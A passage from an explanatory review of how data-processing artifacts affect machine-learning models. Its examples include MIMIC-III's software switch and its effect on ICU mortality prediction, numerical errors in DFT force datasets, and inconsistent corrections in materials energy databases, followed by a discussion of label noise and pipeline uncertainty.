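The performance of models using raw measurements dropped rapidly in 2008. Medical care and the mix of patients may have changed around the same time, but the expert-grouped models were tested on the same patients and their performance fell much less. The new item numbers therefore probably caused most of the random forest's 0.29 drop.

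Predictions of long stays suffered less. The random forest's AUROC fell by 0.10 with raw measurements and by 0.03 with expert grouping.

### Why the random split scored too high

In logistic regression, the simplest example of the problem, a patient's score includes the terms *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is the heart rate under item 211, *x*₂ is the heart rate under item 220045, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the learned weights.

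If all the training stays come from CareVue, *x*₂ is always empty and cannot help to predict anything, so the usual penalty on large weights keeps *w*₂ at zero. For a MetaVision patient, *x*₁ is empty and *w*₂ is zero, so a dangerously fast heart rate has no effect on the score. The same happens with every other raw measurement, which leaves the model with only gender and race.

A random split puts stays from both systems into the training set, so the model learns weights for both systems' item numbers. The test then measures how well the model predicts for new patients whose measurements use item numbers that were in the training set. A hospital switching to new software would have no stays from the new system to train on.

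For the random forest, the random split overstated the yearly average by about 0.05 with raw measurements and 0.02 with expert grouping. Part of this gap may come from differences in training data, because the random-split model trained on half of all the stays and the models for the first test years had far fewer. The average also doesn't show how poorly the models did in the worst years.

The random split could also favour the wrong method. With that split, AUROC was higher on compressed measurements than on raw ones for both logistic regression (0.79 against 0.71) and LSTM (0.75 against 0.70). In the time-ordered tests, compressed measurements consistently did worse than raw ones.

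### Why retraining did not help quickly

Retraining each year on all earlier data should let a model learn the new item numbers, but most of the raw models did not recover quickly. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data. Nestor and colleagues suggest this may be because of how it handles missing values.

By a rough calculation, the new data accumulate slowly. If the 21,877 stays were spread evenly over 12 years and the switch came in mid-2008, the training set for 2009 would contain about 900 MetaVision stays, or 6% of the total. At the average death rate, only about 70 of those patients would have died. The training set for 2010 would contain about 2,700 MetaVision stays, or 17%.

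A shortage of new examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the models for 2003 had also trained on only about 2,200 stays. The old records may have skewed the choice of model settings. Nestor and colleagues chose each model's settings by testing it on parts of the training data, and for years after the switch most of those data still came from CareVue. They did not test this explanation.

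Training only on the previous year's records excludes those from the old system once the new one has been in use for a full year, but it cannot prevent the initial fall in performance. An earlier paper, *Rethinking clinical prediction* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2018), found that random forests trained this way also did badly at the switch.

### Grouping equivalent measurements

Expert grouping solves the heart-rate problem by putting items 211 and 220045 into one input with one weight, so what a model learns from CareVue patients also applies to MetaVision patients. The experts also combined measurements of the same thing taken in different ways, such as blood sugar from a finger prick and from a laboratory sample.

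Grouping also reduces the share of missing values to 78%, a benefit unrelated to the software change. This probably explains much of the improvement for logistic regression, whose AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.85 even in the random split.

The relationships the models learned from grouped data lasted surprisingly well. In the 2018 paper, a random forest trained on 1,982 patients from 2001 and 2002 predicted deaths in 2012 with an AUROC of 0.744.

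Automatic grouping was less effective. It preserved some of the performance of GRU-D and logistic regression after the switch but did not help the random forest or LSTM. Expert grouping takes more work because specialists have to build new categories for each archive, though researchers can share them. Bennett, Plečko and colleagues (2021) published *ricu*, software with a common dictionary of about 100 clinical concepts for four ICU archives. It looks up heart rate under both item numbers in MIMIC-III.

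Even with expert grouping, the LSTM's AUROC fell by 0.13. Grouping cannot correct for changes in how often staff take a measurement or in what they write down.

### What MIMIC-IV discloses about dates

The curators later changed their minds about which part of the date to hide. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022) explain in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset* that they had kept the weekday and season so that researchers could study how these affect care. They hid the year because all three together would narrow down the real date too far. Researchers turned out to need the year more, because it lets them study how care changes over time.

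MIMIC-IV, first released in 2020, hides the weekday and season and gives an approximate year. Each patient has one shifted "anchor" year and a three-year period that contains the real year (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). If the anchor year is 2158 and the period is 2011–2013, a stay dated 2158 took place in 2011, 2012 or 2013, and a stay dated 2160 took place about two years later.

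This is precise enough for a time-ordered test. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a test that trains the model on patients from 2008–2016 and holds out those from 2017–2019 and 2020–2022. The test assigns each stay to the patient's anchor period, which can be off by a year.

MIMIC-IV contains only MetaVision data for the ICU, so researchers cannot use it to test how the 2008 switch would affect a model. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012, but patients have new identifiers in MIMIC-IV, so researchers cannot match them. To prevent double counting, the curators released a subset of MIMIC-III with only CareVue patients who do not appear in MIMIC-IV. This removed 6,636 people who had returned to the hospital later and so had survived their earlier stays. Deaths are overrepresented among the remaining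 patients, so a model trained on this subset and MIMIC-IV could learn to associate CareVue records with a higher risk of death.

MIMIC-IV also spans software changes. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) report in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* that the hospital introduced barcode scanning for medicines between 2014 and 2016. Earlier stays may therefore lack scanning records.

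The curators accidentally changed the item numbers of some laboratory tests in version 3.0, released in July 2024. They restored the old numbers in October and explained the mistake in the release notes. Until then, a model trained on the previous version could have failed to recognise those tests, even though nothing had changed at the hospital.

### Tests of newer models

Many recent health-record models are foundation models that process a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes, much as a language model processes text. They can have the same problem with unfamiliar codes. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) reports that one such model, CLMBR-T-Base, recognised only 16% of the 50,702 codes in UK Biobank, a large British health archive.

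A model can still predict well when many of the codes are unfamiliar. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) tested models pretrained at SickKids, a children's hospital, on MIMIC data. Although 69.8% of the events were outside the models' vocabulary, the best one had an average AUROC of 0.815 over 13 tasks, compared with 0.842 for the best model trained on MIMIC from the start.

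How much a model's performance drops on new data also depends on the outcome it predicts. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) describes a model trained on MIMIC-IV data from before the COVID-19 pandemic and tested on pandemic patients at a Chicago hospital. Its predictions of ICU admission and mechanical ventilation became much worse, while its predictions of death were affected far less. Further training on local data helped substantially. Because both the hospital and the period changed, the test cannot show how much of the drop came from differences in record-keeping.

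Two remedies resemble the grouping of item numbers. One replaces each code with its description in words, so that a language model can treat two codes for heart rate as the same. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) instead uses a language model to match local codes to standard ones. Paracetamol, for example, may have one code in US data but hundreds in Taiwanese insurance claims.

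Hospitals may still measure patients differently after their codes are matched. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested this with conventional models instead of foundation models. Some used only the latest measurements, others added trends over 48 hours, and a third group also used the frequency and timing of measurements.

Trends improved predictions in every test, including one where models trained on CareVue patients were tested on MetaVision patients. The timing of measurements also helped within the Boston hospital. But when Pike trained models on MetaVision patients and tested them on eICU, an archive from more than 200 US hospitals, timing gave no clear benefit, and it made predictions slightly worse when every hospital was weighted equally. Models trained on eICU did benefit from timing when tested in Boston, perhaps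 because they had learned from many hospitals' routines.

Pike also had to leave out the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness, because the archives recorded it too differently to match reliably.

*ICare-DT* (2026) also reports results on CareVue data, from early versions of a model for forecasting the condition of ICU patients. The developers trained these versions on eICU and adapted them to CareVue-era stays. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.794 with 1% of the CareVue training data and 0.864 with all of it. The models had learned from the old system's records before the test, so these scores do not show how they would perform immediately after an unexpected switch.

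None of these studies trained a foundation model on CareVue stays and tested it unchanged on MetaVision stays. The public column in MIMIC-III makes this experiment possible without the real dates. Running it once with item numbers and once with written descriptions would show how much the descriptions protect a model from a software change.

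## Computed molecular forces from older chemistry software

When the Boston hospital changed its record-keeping software, the item numbers changed but the heart rates did not. But many chemistry archives contain values computed by software, so an approximation in one version of a program can alter the values themselves.

### How programs compute forces

Density functional theory (DFT) is an approximate way to calculate the energy of a group of atoms from the density of their electrons. The force on an atom in direction *x* is −d*E*/d*x*, the rate at which the energy *E* falls as the atom moves that way.

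Users of DFT choose a functional, a formula for the part of the energy that no one can calculate exactly. They also choose a basis set, the mathematical functions from which the program builds the electron distribution. A larger basis set can describe finer detail. The program evaluates some integrals on a grid of points and repeats the calculation until the energy changes by less than a chosen threshold. Coarse grids and loose thresholds save time but leave numerical errors.

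The computing time for DFT typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Researchers therefore train machine-learned interatomic potentials, models that predict DFT energies and forces from atomic positions. In *Insights into CO dimerization at electrified Cu interfaces*, Sahoo, Maraschin and colleagues (2025) used one to simulate a reaction on copper about a million times faster than DFT could. Researchers train these models on values from archives of DFT calculations, including any numerical errors in them.

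### A three-atom check

The forces on the atoms in an isolated molecule must sum to zero, because the atoms push and pull only on each other. If the computed force on atom *i* is *Fᵢ* + *eᵢ*, where *Fᵢ* is the correct force and *eᵢ* the error, the correct forces cancel and the computed forces sum to Σ*eᵢ*. A nonzero sum, called a net force, therefore reveals an error without any reference data.

The table shows a made-up example of a stretched carbon dioxide molecule, with all the forces along its axis. The forces are in meV/Å, or thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre).

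| | Correct force | Calculation A | Calculation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First oxygen | 120 | 121 | 130 |
| Carbon | −70 | −68 | −80 |
| Second oxygen | −50 | −47 | −50 |
| Net force | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Net force per atom | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0 | 2.2 | 8.2 |

Calculation A fails the check. Calculation B passes, although its errors are almost four times as large, because they cancel.

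Errors are also harder to detect in larger molecules. If they are independent and have a typical size σ in each direction, the net force per atom in a molecule of *N* atoms is typically σ√(3/*N*). For σ = 5 meV/Å, this is 5 meV/Å for three atoms and 0.87 meV/Å for 100 atoms.

A program can also hide a nonzero net force by subtracting the average force from the force on every atom. In calculation A, subtracting 2 from each force brings the sum to zero but leaves an error of 1 on each oxygen.

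### Net forces in eight sets of calculations

Kuryla, Berger and colleagues (2025) applied this check to seven molecular datasets in *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* They set a net force threshold of 1 meV/Å per atom, because structures above it tended to have errors above 1 meV/Å in the individual forces. One of the datasets, ANI-1x, has two parts, with about 5 million structures calculated using a small basis set and 4.6 million using a large one.

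Net forces were negligible in most or all of ANI-1xbb, QCML and the small-basis part of ANI-1x. They were zero within numerical precision in OMol25, a set of 100 million calculations. The other four sets had larger net forces. Kuryla and colleagues recomputed 1,000 random structures from each of these four, using the same functional and basis set but stricter numerical settings. The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between the old and new forces.

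| Dataset | Program | Share below the threshold | Difference after recomputing (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI-1x, large basis | ORCA 4 | 0.1% | 33.2 |
| AIMNet2 | ORCA 5 | 42.8% | 4.80 |
| Transition1x | ORCA 5 | 60.8% | 26.9 |
| SPICE | Psi4 | 98.6% | 1.73 |

Most of the ANI-1x sample had large differences. In Transition1x a few extreme structures were responsible, and without them the figure falls to 4.01.

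The SPICE figure probably overstates the errors in a typical structure. The new forces came from ORCA and the old ones from Psi4, and the two programs still differed by 1.52 meV/Å when both used strict settings. The comparison also left out the dispersion correction to the forces, because the reference version of ORCA gave different values for it than either Psi4 or the standalone dispersion program.

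However, SPICE contains rare errors that a random sample of 1,000 can miss. Kuryla and colleagues separately recomputed every SPICE structure with a net force above 50 meV/Å and found that some individual forces were wrong by tens of thousands of meV/Å, often in molecules containing bromine or iodine. SPICE also has structures of up to 110 atoms, according to the review *Studying Noncovalent Interactions in Molecular Systems with Machine Learning*, so moderate errors in its largest molecules could easily stay below the threshold. An earlier version of SPICE supplied most of the training data for *MACE-OFF*, a family of potentials for organic molecules.

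### Why the larger basis set had worse forces

Kuryla and colleagues traced the net forces in the three ORCA datasets to RIJCOSX, an approximation that speeds up some of the slowest integrals. Turning it off removed the net forces. When they recomputed the ANI-1x sample in ORCA 4.2.1 with that version's finest grid, the forces again differed from the reference by 33.2 meV/Å.

The fault depends on the software version. In ORCA 6.0.1, the same approximation, RIJCOSX, leaves negligible net forces. It changes individual forces by an average of less than 1 meV/Å in three of the samples and 2.21 meV/Å in AIMNet2. The net-force check cannot detect these errors either. OMol25 used RIJCOSX in ORCA 6, so its zero net forces do not show that every force is exact.

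The choice of grid also affects the computed forces. Switching from ORCA's finest grid to its default one changed the forces by 1 to 3 meV/Å in the ANI-1x, Transition1x and AIMNet2 samples. In the SPICE structures tested, a denser grid in Psi4 nearly eliminated the net forces.

The large-basis part of ANI-1x was meant to be more accurate. In *The ANI-1ccx and ANI-1x data sets*, Smith, Zubatyuk and colleagues (2020) report calculating the small-basis part with a program called Gaussian 09 and the large-basis part with another, ORCA. The larger basis set reduced one source of error, but the change of program introduced another. The small-basis forces are not necessarily more accurate, though, because a small basis set can distort the forces while leaving their sum at zero.

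Although the change of program was documented, the errors it introduced were not. The main text of Smith and colleagues' paper omits the ORCA version, the grid and the use of RIJCOSX, so readers could not have identified the problem from it.

### Errors in the data compared with errors in the models

General-purpose potentials typically have force errors of tens of meV/Å, and the best reach about 10. Kuryla and colleagues argue that errors in the data should be much smaller than this, ideally 1 meV/Å or less.

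If the model's errors and the data's errors are independent, their squares add up to the square of the measured test error. A model with a true error of 10 meV/Å would score √(10² + 4.8²) = 11.1 on data as noisy as AIMNet2's, but 34.7 on data as noisy as the large-basis part of ANI-1x. A model with a true error of 15 would score 36.4 on the ANI-1x data, so the two models would look almost equally good.

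The effect on training is less certain. Kuryla and colleagues expect errors of around 30 meV/Å to limit models significantly, but they did not train any models to test this.

### Training on imprecise calculations

Baghishov, Janssen and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on beryllium in *Application-specific Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*. They calculated the energies and forces for 20,000 arrangements of atoms at six levels of precision. The lowest level took about 8 seconds per arrangement and the highest nearly 1,000. They trained models on half of the arrangements at each level, then tested every model against the highest-level results for the other half.

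The table shows root-mean-square errors for their most complex model, with training weighted towards forces. Force errors are in meV/Å and energy errors in meV per atom.

| Precision of training data | Force error in data | Force error of model | Energy error in data | Energy error of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lowest) | 418 | 243 | 497 | 458 |
| Level 2 | 163 | 117 | 64 | 50 |
| Level 3 | 78 | 109 | 15 | 9 |
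| Level 4 | 51 | 107 | 6 | 8 |
| Level 6 (highest) | Reference | 107 | Reference | 8 |

Force errors in the data largely averaged out. At level 2, errors of 163 meV/Å raised the model's force error only from 107 to 117 meV/Å. The model reproduced much more of the energy errors, which were more systematic. Simpler models were less sensitive to imprecise data because they could not fit its irregularities.

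These results may not apply to the best current potentials. Even with the best data, the beryllium model had a force error of 107 meV/Å, about ten times the error of those potentials. An error that large could hide errors in the data that would limit a more accurate model.

An experiment with artificial noise by Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026) supports this concern, in *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*. They used a simple formula for the forces between argon atoms, so they knew the exact values. They added random noise to the training data and tested the models on clean data. The noise had little effect until it exceeded the models' existing error. The error of MACE, a type of neural network, increased least. Real DFT errors may be harder to average out than this noise because, as Baghishov and colleagues point out, similar arrangements of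 atoms tend to have similar errors.

Sahoo and colleagues studied a more realistic case, a dataset called OC25 with about 7.8 million calculations of solid surfaces in contact with liquids. They used a loose threshold for the training data and one a hundred times stricter for the test data. To their surprise, models trained on the loose calculations could still predict the strict forces. They did not report a matching model trained on strict calculations, so the result does not show how much the loose threshold reduced accuracy.

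They still removed the worst calculations, those with a total net force above 1,000 meV/Å. For an average structure of 144 atoms, this cutoff is about 7 meV/Å per atom, seven times Kuryla and colleagues' threshold.

### Mixed settings in materials databases

Databases of solid materials can have the same numerical problem. In one part of OMat24, a large materials dataset from Meta, Kuryla and colleagues found that 65% of structures had net forces above the threshold, and thousands had net forces above 100 meV/Å per atom. The cause was a loose convergence setting. Making it much stricter reduced the net force on an example structure from 14.9 to 0.18 meV/Å.

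By contrast, they found negligible net forces in the part of MPtrj they checked. *CHGNet* (2023) describes how its developers assembled this widely used training set from about 1.58 million structures in the Materials Project, a public database of DFT calculations. But MPtrj contains a different inconsistency, which the net-force check cannot detect.

Most of these calculations use a functional called PBE, which is inaccurate for many metal oxides. A common remedy, the Hubbard *U* correction, adds an energy term for certain electrons in the metal. It works poorly for pure metals, so the Materials Project applies it only when the simulated cell contains oxygen or fluorine along with one of eight metals, including iron, nickel and chromium.

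Warford, Thiemann and Csányi (2026) show in *Better without U* why this rule causes trouble for trained models. In plain PBE, a slab of 72 chromium atoms has an energy of −673 eV and an oxygen molecule −9.9 eV. When they are placed far apart in one cell, the total is −683 eV, the sum of their separate energies. Under the Materials Project's rule, the oxygen switches on the correction for the chromium, and the energy of the combined cell rises although the two are not in contact.

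Across 25,094 structures, the correction raised the energy by an average of 2.5 eV per corrected atom. A model trained on calculations with and without the correction can therefore learn that energy rises when oxygen approaches a bare metal, as if the metal repelled it. In Warford and colleagues' tests, a model trained on OMat24 predicted that oxygen would not bind to any of the eight metals. In other simulations, slabs of iron and iron oxide drifted apart when they should have stuck together.

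Models trained on OMat24 did worse than those trained on MPtrj, even though OMat24 is over 60 times larger and uses the same rule. Warford and colleagues link this to the lower concentration of oxygen in OMat24's corrected structures, where the nearest oxygen is more often at the edge of the region the model considers around a metal atom.

To test the cause, they compared three versions of one model, trained on the same MPtrj structures with different energies. One used the raw energies. Another used an existing correction designed to match experiments on which compounds are stable. For the third, they shifted the energy by a constant for each corrected metal atom, chosen to bring the two kinds of calculation into line:

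*E*(shifted) = *E*(raw) + Σ *n*(*M*) Δ*E*(*M*)

Here *n*(*M*) is the number of atoms of metal *M* and Δ*E*(*M*) is the shift for that metal. The model with raw energies predicted too weak a bond between oxygen and each of the eight metals. The third version's average error on those metals was less than half the second's. Since only the energies differed, this is strong evidence that the mixed settings caused much of the problem. The shift cannot correct the forces, because adding a constant to the energy does not change its slope.

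The Materials Project had documented its rule, but most developers overlooked the consequences and trained on the raw energies. CHGNet's developers adjusted the energies with the correction designed for stability.

### Recalculating with one set of settings

Another solution is to recalculate everything in the same way. Kaplan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for MatPES, the dataset they describe in *A Foundational Potential Energy Surface Dataset for Materials*. They note that the Materials Project's settings had also changed over more than a decade as methods improved. The PBE part of MatPES has about 435,000 structures, all calculated without the Hubbard correction.

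A model trained on MatPES had an average energy error of 31 meV per atom on MatPES test structures, compared with 698 meV per atom for a model of the same design trained on MPtrj. Kaplan and colleagues attribute the high error to the mixed calculations in MPtrj. But the test energies were computed with MatPES's own settings, which gave the MatPES-trained model an advantage.

In *Democratizing Atomistic Simulation Workflows for the AI Era with the Quantum Accelerator*, Rosen, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how large this advantage can be by testing a MatPES-trained model on 100 structures from another dataset. Its energy error was 260.8 meV per atom against the published energies and 50.4 meV per atom after they recalculated the energies with MatPES settings. Its force error fell from 191.5 to 146.0 meV/Å.

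Kaplan and colleagues also heated simulated battery materials until the simulations broke down, a test that does not depend on DFT energies. Models trained on MatPES remained stable at higher temperatures than models of the same design trained on Materials Project data or OMat24. MatPES's consistent settings may have contributed, but it also has a different mix of structures, including many from room-temperature simulations.

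## When a model absorbs an artifact, averages it out or exposes it

The beryllium models averaged out much of the error in their training forces but reproduced most of the error in the energies. Faulty data also affected the models in the other cases in different ways. The table compares the cases, with separate rows where one field had two artifacts.

| Case | Change | Documentation | Where the artifact was | Link to the answer | Measured effect on a model | How people found it |
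|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic sea ice | Faulty join between satellites | Undocumented | Targets | Part of the recorded extent | Fitted trend of 5,600 instead of 14,100 km² a year | Subtracting two versions |
| Ocean temperature | Readings cut to whole degrees, changing buckets | Truncation overlooked, bucket details mostly missing | Inputs or targets | Part of the recorded temperature | Gap-filling models kept known biases | Comparing ships with each other and with land |
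| ERA5, Ethiopia | Late reports treated as on time | Procedure documented, error not | Inputs, targets and test data | Part of the target on scattered days | Jumps not reproduced, 0.14 °C warm bias | Comparing forecasts with training data |
| ERA5, window joins | Separate fits for each 12 hours | Known by 2023, overlooked or accepted | Inputs and targets | Part of the target at fixed hours | Jumps reproduced | Jumps in hourly values |
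| Sentinel-2 | Offset of 1,000 units | Documented, probably misapplied | Inputs, and targets when models rebuild images | None known | Mixed results from one retrained network | Fluctuating training loss, then a histogram |
| MRI | Padding and compression | Often undocumented | Inputs, targets and test data | Same processing for every image | Errors 26–42% lower with 2× padding | Comparing processed and raw scans |
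| Tumour slides | Different stains and scanners | Hospital documented, effect overlooked | Inputs | Strong where hospitals' patients differed | AUROC 0.069 lower with hospitals apart | Training a network to identify hospitals |
| Cancer microbiome | Human reads counted as microbes, batch correction | Contamination overlooked, correction possibly misapplied | Inputs | Strong after the correction | 14 of 32 models did as well on all-zero microbes | Recounting the original reads |
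| Intensive care | New item numbers | Documented but easily overlooked | Inputs | None known | AUROC up to 0.29 lower | Testing on later years |
| Molecular forces | Approximation in ORCA | Program documented, errors not | Targets and test data | Part of the target | None | Summing the forces in each molecule |
| Materials energies | Correction applied to some structures | Documented but overlooked | Targets | Part of the target, set by the elements present | Bonds with oxygen too weak | Simulating oxygen near metals |

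The artifacts in the two ERA5 rows are both sudden jumps. HourGlass reproduced the jumps that came at fixed hours, but GraphCast did not reproduce those that came on scattered days.

### Errors that the inputs predict

If each target is the true value plus an artifact *b*, the artifact has two parts:

*b* = *m*(*x*) + *r*

Here *m*(*x*) is the average artifact among records with the same inputs *x*, and *r* is the part that the inputs cannot predict. A model that minimises squared error and has enough data will reproduce *m*(*x*), while *r* remains as a difference between the model's predictions and its training data.

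The jumps between assimilation windows always come at 09 and 21 UTC, so a model can predict when they occur from any input that indicates the time of day. In the Materials Project, the elements in a structure determine whether the Hubbard correction applies. A model can therefore learn nearly all of the resulting shift in energy.

Whether a jump occurs in the data for Ethiopia depends on whether stations report late and whether their noon readings pass ERA5's check. GraphCast's inputs don't include station reports, so they contain little information that would help predict a jump.

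### The expected and measured bias in GraphCast

Suppose that an error of size *b* occurs on a share *p* of days, and that the inputs give no warning of it. If a model adds a constant *c* to the true temperature, its average squared error is

(1 − *p*)*c*² + *p*(*b* − *c*)²

This is smallest when *c* = *pb*. For an error of 5 °C on 7% of days, the best correction is 0.35 °C, which makes every forecast slightly too warm. (A model trained to minimise absolute error would do best with no correction, because it approaches the median, and most days are sound.)

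GraphCast's measured bias on error-free days was only 0.14 °C. Much of the gap between this and the expected correction comes from assuming an error of 5 °C, the worst case. With a more typical error of 3 °C, the expected correction is 0.21 °C, or 0.11 °C if errors were as rare over the whole training period as in the four earlier years.

The measured figure may also understate how far the errors shifted GraphCast, because its forecasts are usually slightly too cold over land. Christensen and colleagues report that the Ethiopian bias is 2.46 standard deviations above the average for land regions of the same size, and that 9.3% of regions have a bias below −0.14 °C. If the biases roughly follow a bell curve, the average is about −0.04 °C, which puts Ethiopia about 0.18 °C above it. Small warm errors in ERA5 could hide a little more of the shift, because they would make GraphCast look too cold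 and the comparison excluded only days when GraphCast was more than 1.5 °C colder than ERA5.

The bias could also have been reduced because the errors are more common on days when the temperature varies little, and GraphCast's inputs may partly identify such days. In an extreme case, the risk of an error would be 70% on a tenth of days and zero on the rest. A model that could identify the risky days would correct only those forecasts, and its average bias on error-free days would be 0.07 °C. Christensen and colleagues averaged the bias over all error-free days, so it is unclear whether GraphCast made larger corrections on the riskier ones.

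The correction also reduces the training loss only slightly, so GraphCast may not have learned it in full. With 5 °C errors on 7% of days, the best correction lowers the average squared error from 1.75 to 1.63, and only for one variable at one time of day in a small part of the world.

Christensen and colleagues suggest giving uncertain analyses less weight in training. In Ethiopia this would help only slightly, because ERA5's uncertainty estimate was barely higher on the days with the largest errors. If developers weighted each day by the inverse square of its uncertainty, a faulty day would still count 78% as much as a sound one. For errors of 3 °C on 7% of days, the best correction would fall only from 0.21 to 0.17 °C.

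### Random mistakes in labels

Averaging also works for yes-or-no labels when the mistakes are random. *Classifying Exoplanet Candidates with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that detects planets in light curves, which are records of a star's brightness over time. Its developers simulated 24,000 light curves and reversed a share of the training labels. Performance fell only gradually until about 45% of the labels were wrong, then collapsed.

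This pattern follows from a formula. If the true probability of a planet is *t* and a share *q* of labels are reversed at random, the probability of a positive label is *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*t*. As long as *q* is below 0.5, stars more likely to have a planet are also more likely to have a positive label, so the model can still rank them correctly. At *q* = 0.45, however, a star that certainly has a planet has a positive label 55% of the time and a star that certainly has none has one 45% of the time, which leaves little signal. If *q* is above 0.5, the ranking reverses.

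If one faulty detector had produced all the wrong labels, the errors might not average out, because the model could learn to predict them from any trace of that detector in the light curves.

A model can be more accurate than its labels. *Using Neural Networks for Data Cleaning in Weather Datasets* (2024) describes a network trained to locate tropical storms, with positions from the IBTrACS archive as labels. Some of those positions do not match the wind field. When people compared the two sets of positions, they preferred the network's, even for storms in the training data.

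### When a disagreement reveals the fault

The unpredictable part of an artifact can expose it. If GraphCast adds 0.2 °C to every forecast and ERA5 is 3 °C too warm on a faulty day, the two differ by 2.8 °C on that day but by only 0.2 °C on a sound day. The faulty days stand out because most of the training data were sound.

Malarvizhi Arulraj, Veljko Petkovic and colleagues (2025) were training a neural network to predict the total water vapour in the air from simulated measurements by a future satellite sensor. They discovered that a mistake in matching times had affected a small part of their dataset. To test the effect, they trained networks with different shares of mistimed data, according to *Using Machine Learning to Identify Data Contamination*, a summary from ESSIC, an Earth science centre at the University of Maryland.

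When a network was trained on a mixture of sound and mistimed data, mapping the differences between its predictions and the ERA5 values showed patterns shaped like satellite orbits, which revealed the fault. These patterns were less noticeable when 25% or 100% of the training data were mistimed. A network trained only on mistimed data did not reveal the problem, and the fault became easier to detect as the mistimed share fell. The summary gives no error values, so it does not show how much clean data is enough.

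The result for 25% is somewhat surprising. If the mistiming added a constant error that the inputs could not predict, the network would absorb a quarter of it and leave three quarters visible. The inputs may have helped the network predict the mistimed values, or the network's errors may have grown everywhere, making the orbit patterns harder to see.

Long training can also hide labelling mistakes. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained two networks on a collection of small photographs, 40.2% of which human annotators had mislabelled. After two passes through the data, the networks' errors were still clearly larger on the wrong labels. After 40 passes, they had memorised at least 99% of the wrong labels, so comparing predictions with labels caught at most 1% of them.

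Some evidence survived in the gradients, which describe how each example would change the network's internal numbers if training continued. Once a network has learned a label, the gradient becomes small, but its pattern still depends on both the picture and the label. A photograph of a cat labelled as a dog produces a pattern typical of neither class. Li and colleagues flagged a photograph if its pattern fitted better under another label. This method caught 61% of the wrong labels in one network and 72% in the other, and at least 97% of the flagged labels were wrong. It compares each photograph with the average for its labelled class, so it would probably miss a mistake that affected a whole class.

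GraphCast's training data included the dates that Christensen and colleagues examined. If the model had memorised the Ethiopian jumps, its forecasts would have matched ERA5 on those days and would not have exposed the artifact.

### Artifacts in the inputs

A model can use an artifact in the inputs as evidence, even though the artifact does not change the recorded answer. Suppose 80% of patients at hospital A and 20% at hospital B have a certain mutation. A model that recognises the hospital from the artifact starts with odds of the mutation of 4 to 1 for a slide from A and 1 to 4 for a slide from B, then multiplies those odds by the strength of the evidence in the tissue.

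If the tissue favours the mutation by 3 to 1, the final odds for a slide from B are 3 to 4, or a 43% chance, so the model predicts no mutation. If the tissue favours it by 50 to 1, the odds are 12.5 to 1, or 93%, and the model predicts the mutation regardless of the hospital. Using the hospital is reasonable as long as A and B keep the same mix of patients. It causes errors when the mix changes, or when slides from a new hospital look like those from B.

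This could explain why predictions of tumour grade held up when Howard and colleagues trained and tested their models on data from different hospitals, while predictions of genetic ancestry did not. The tissue probably contains much weaker evidence of ancestry than of grade.

Input artifacts can also affect a model's scores without becoming shortcuts. The new item numbers in the intensive-care records lowered the models' scores and the padding in the MRI scans inflated them, though neither artifact favoured a particular answer.

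Only a few of the artifacts in the table were discovered because a model's output did not match its data. Most discoveries required something from outside the finished dataset, such as raw measurements, another version, a neighbouring record or a law of physics.

### The case for treating pipelines as part of the inference

Researchers who download a finished dataset often lack the raw measurements. In their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Zhan and colleagues argue that scientists should therefore treat the processing pipeline as part of the inference. If *x* is the raw measurement and *P* the pipeline, an archive releases *z* = *P*(*x*), and a model learns from *z*. Any conclusion about nature depends on both *P* and the model.

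They see three problems with releasing the output of a single pipeline. Users cannot tell which conclusions other reasonable pipelines would have supported. The limits of a documented pipeline may also be untested, so when a model fails at a new site, nobody knows whether the model or the processing is at fault. Finally, even after good documentation and testing, several pipelines may remain defensible, and choosing one hides the disagreements among them.

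A better model also cannot always repair the damage. If a pipeline turns two different measurements into the same value, no model given only that value can distinguish them. In the Japanese ship records, for example, 14.2 °C and 14.8 °C both became 14 °C.

Zhan and colleagues propose carrying the uncertainty about the pipeline into the conclusion. One way is to average over the defensible pipelines:

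P(conclusion) = Σ P(conclusion | data from pipeline *i*) × P(pipeline *i*)

If a conclusion has a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under three equally plausible pipelines, the average is 0.6. A researcher who used only the first pipeline would report 0.9.

The average covers only the pipelines that someone included, and those pipelines may share a fault. For example, averaging the ocean temperature datasets would have preserved the cold anomaly they had in common. Someone must also decide how plausible each pipeline is.

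Zhan and colleagues also answer the objection that widely used software already standardises processing. They reply that standard software makes results comparable but doesn't test whether a conclusion would hold under a different reasonable choice. Another objection is that testing every pipeline takes too much computation. They suggest testing a limited selection within a fixed computing budget, and storing intermediate results so later studies can reuse them.

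*Reanalyses in the Age of Machine Learning* argues that machine learning increases the need for clear descriptions of how producers make weather reanalyses. Such descriptions need to cover, for example, the separate procedure behind ERA5's two-metre temperatures.

### The EEG audit

Zhan and colleagues tested how much processing affects a conclusion about depression. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have debated for decades whether the difference in activity between the left and right halves of the brain is larger, or takes a different form, in people with depression.

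The audit used two public datasets. One, from Malaysia, has 34 patients with major depression and 30 healthy people. The other, from China, has 24 patients and 29 healthy people. For each person, Zhan and colleagues measured how strongly the signals from pairs of electrodes were related, then compared matching pairs on the left and right sides.

They varied six processing steps:

- automatic initial cleaning, or none
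- four sampling rates
- three choices of frequency filter
- two reference signals
- three ways of handling artifacts such as bad electrodes
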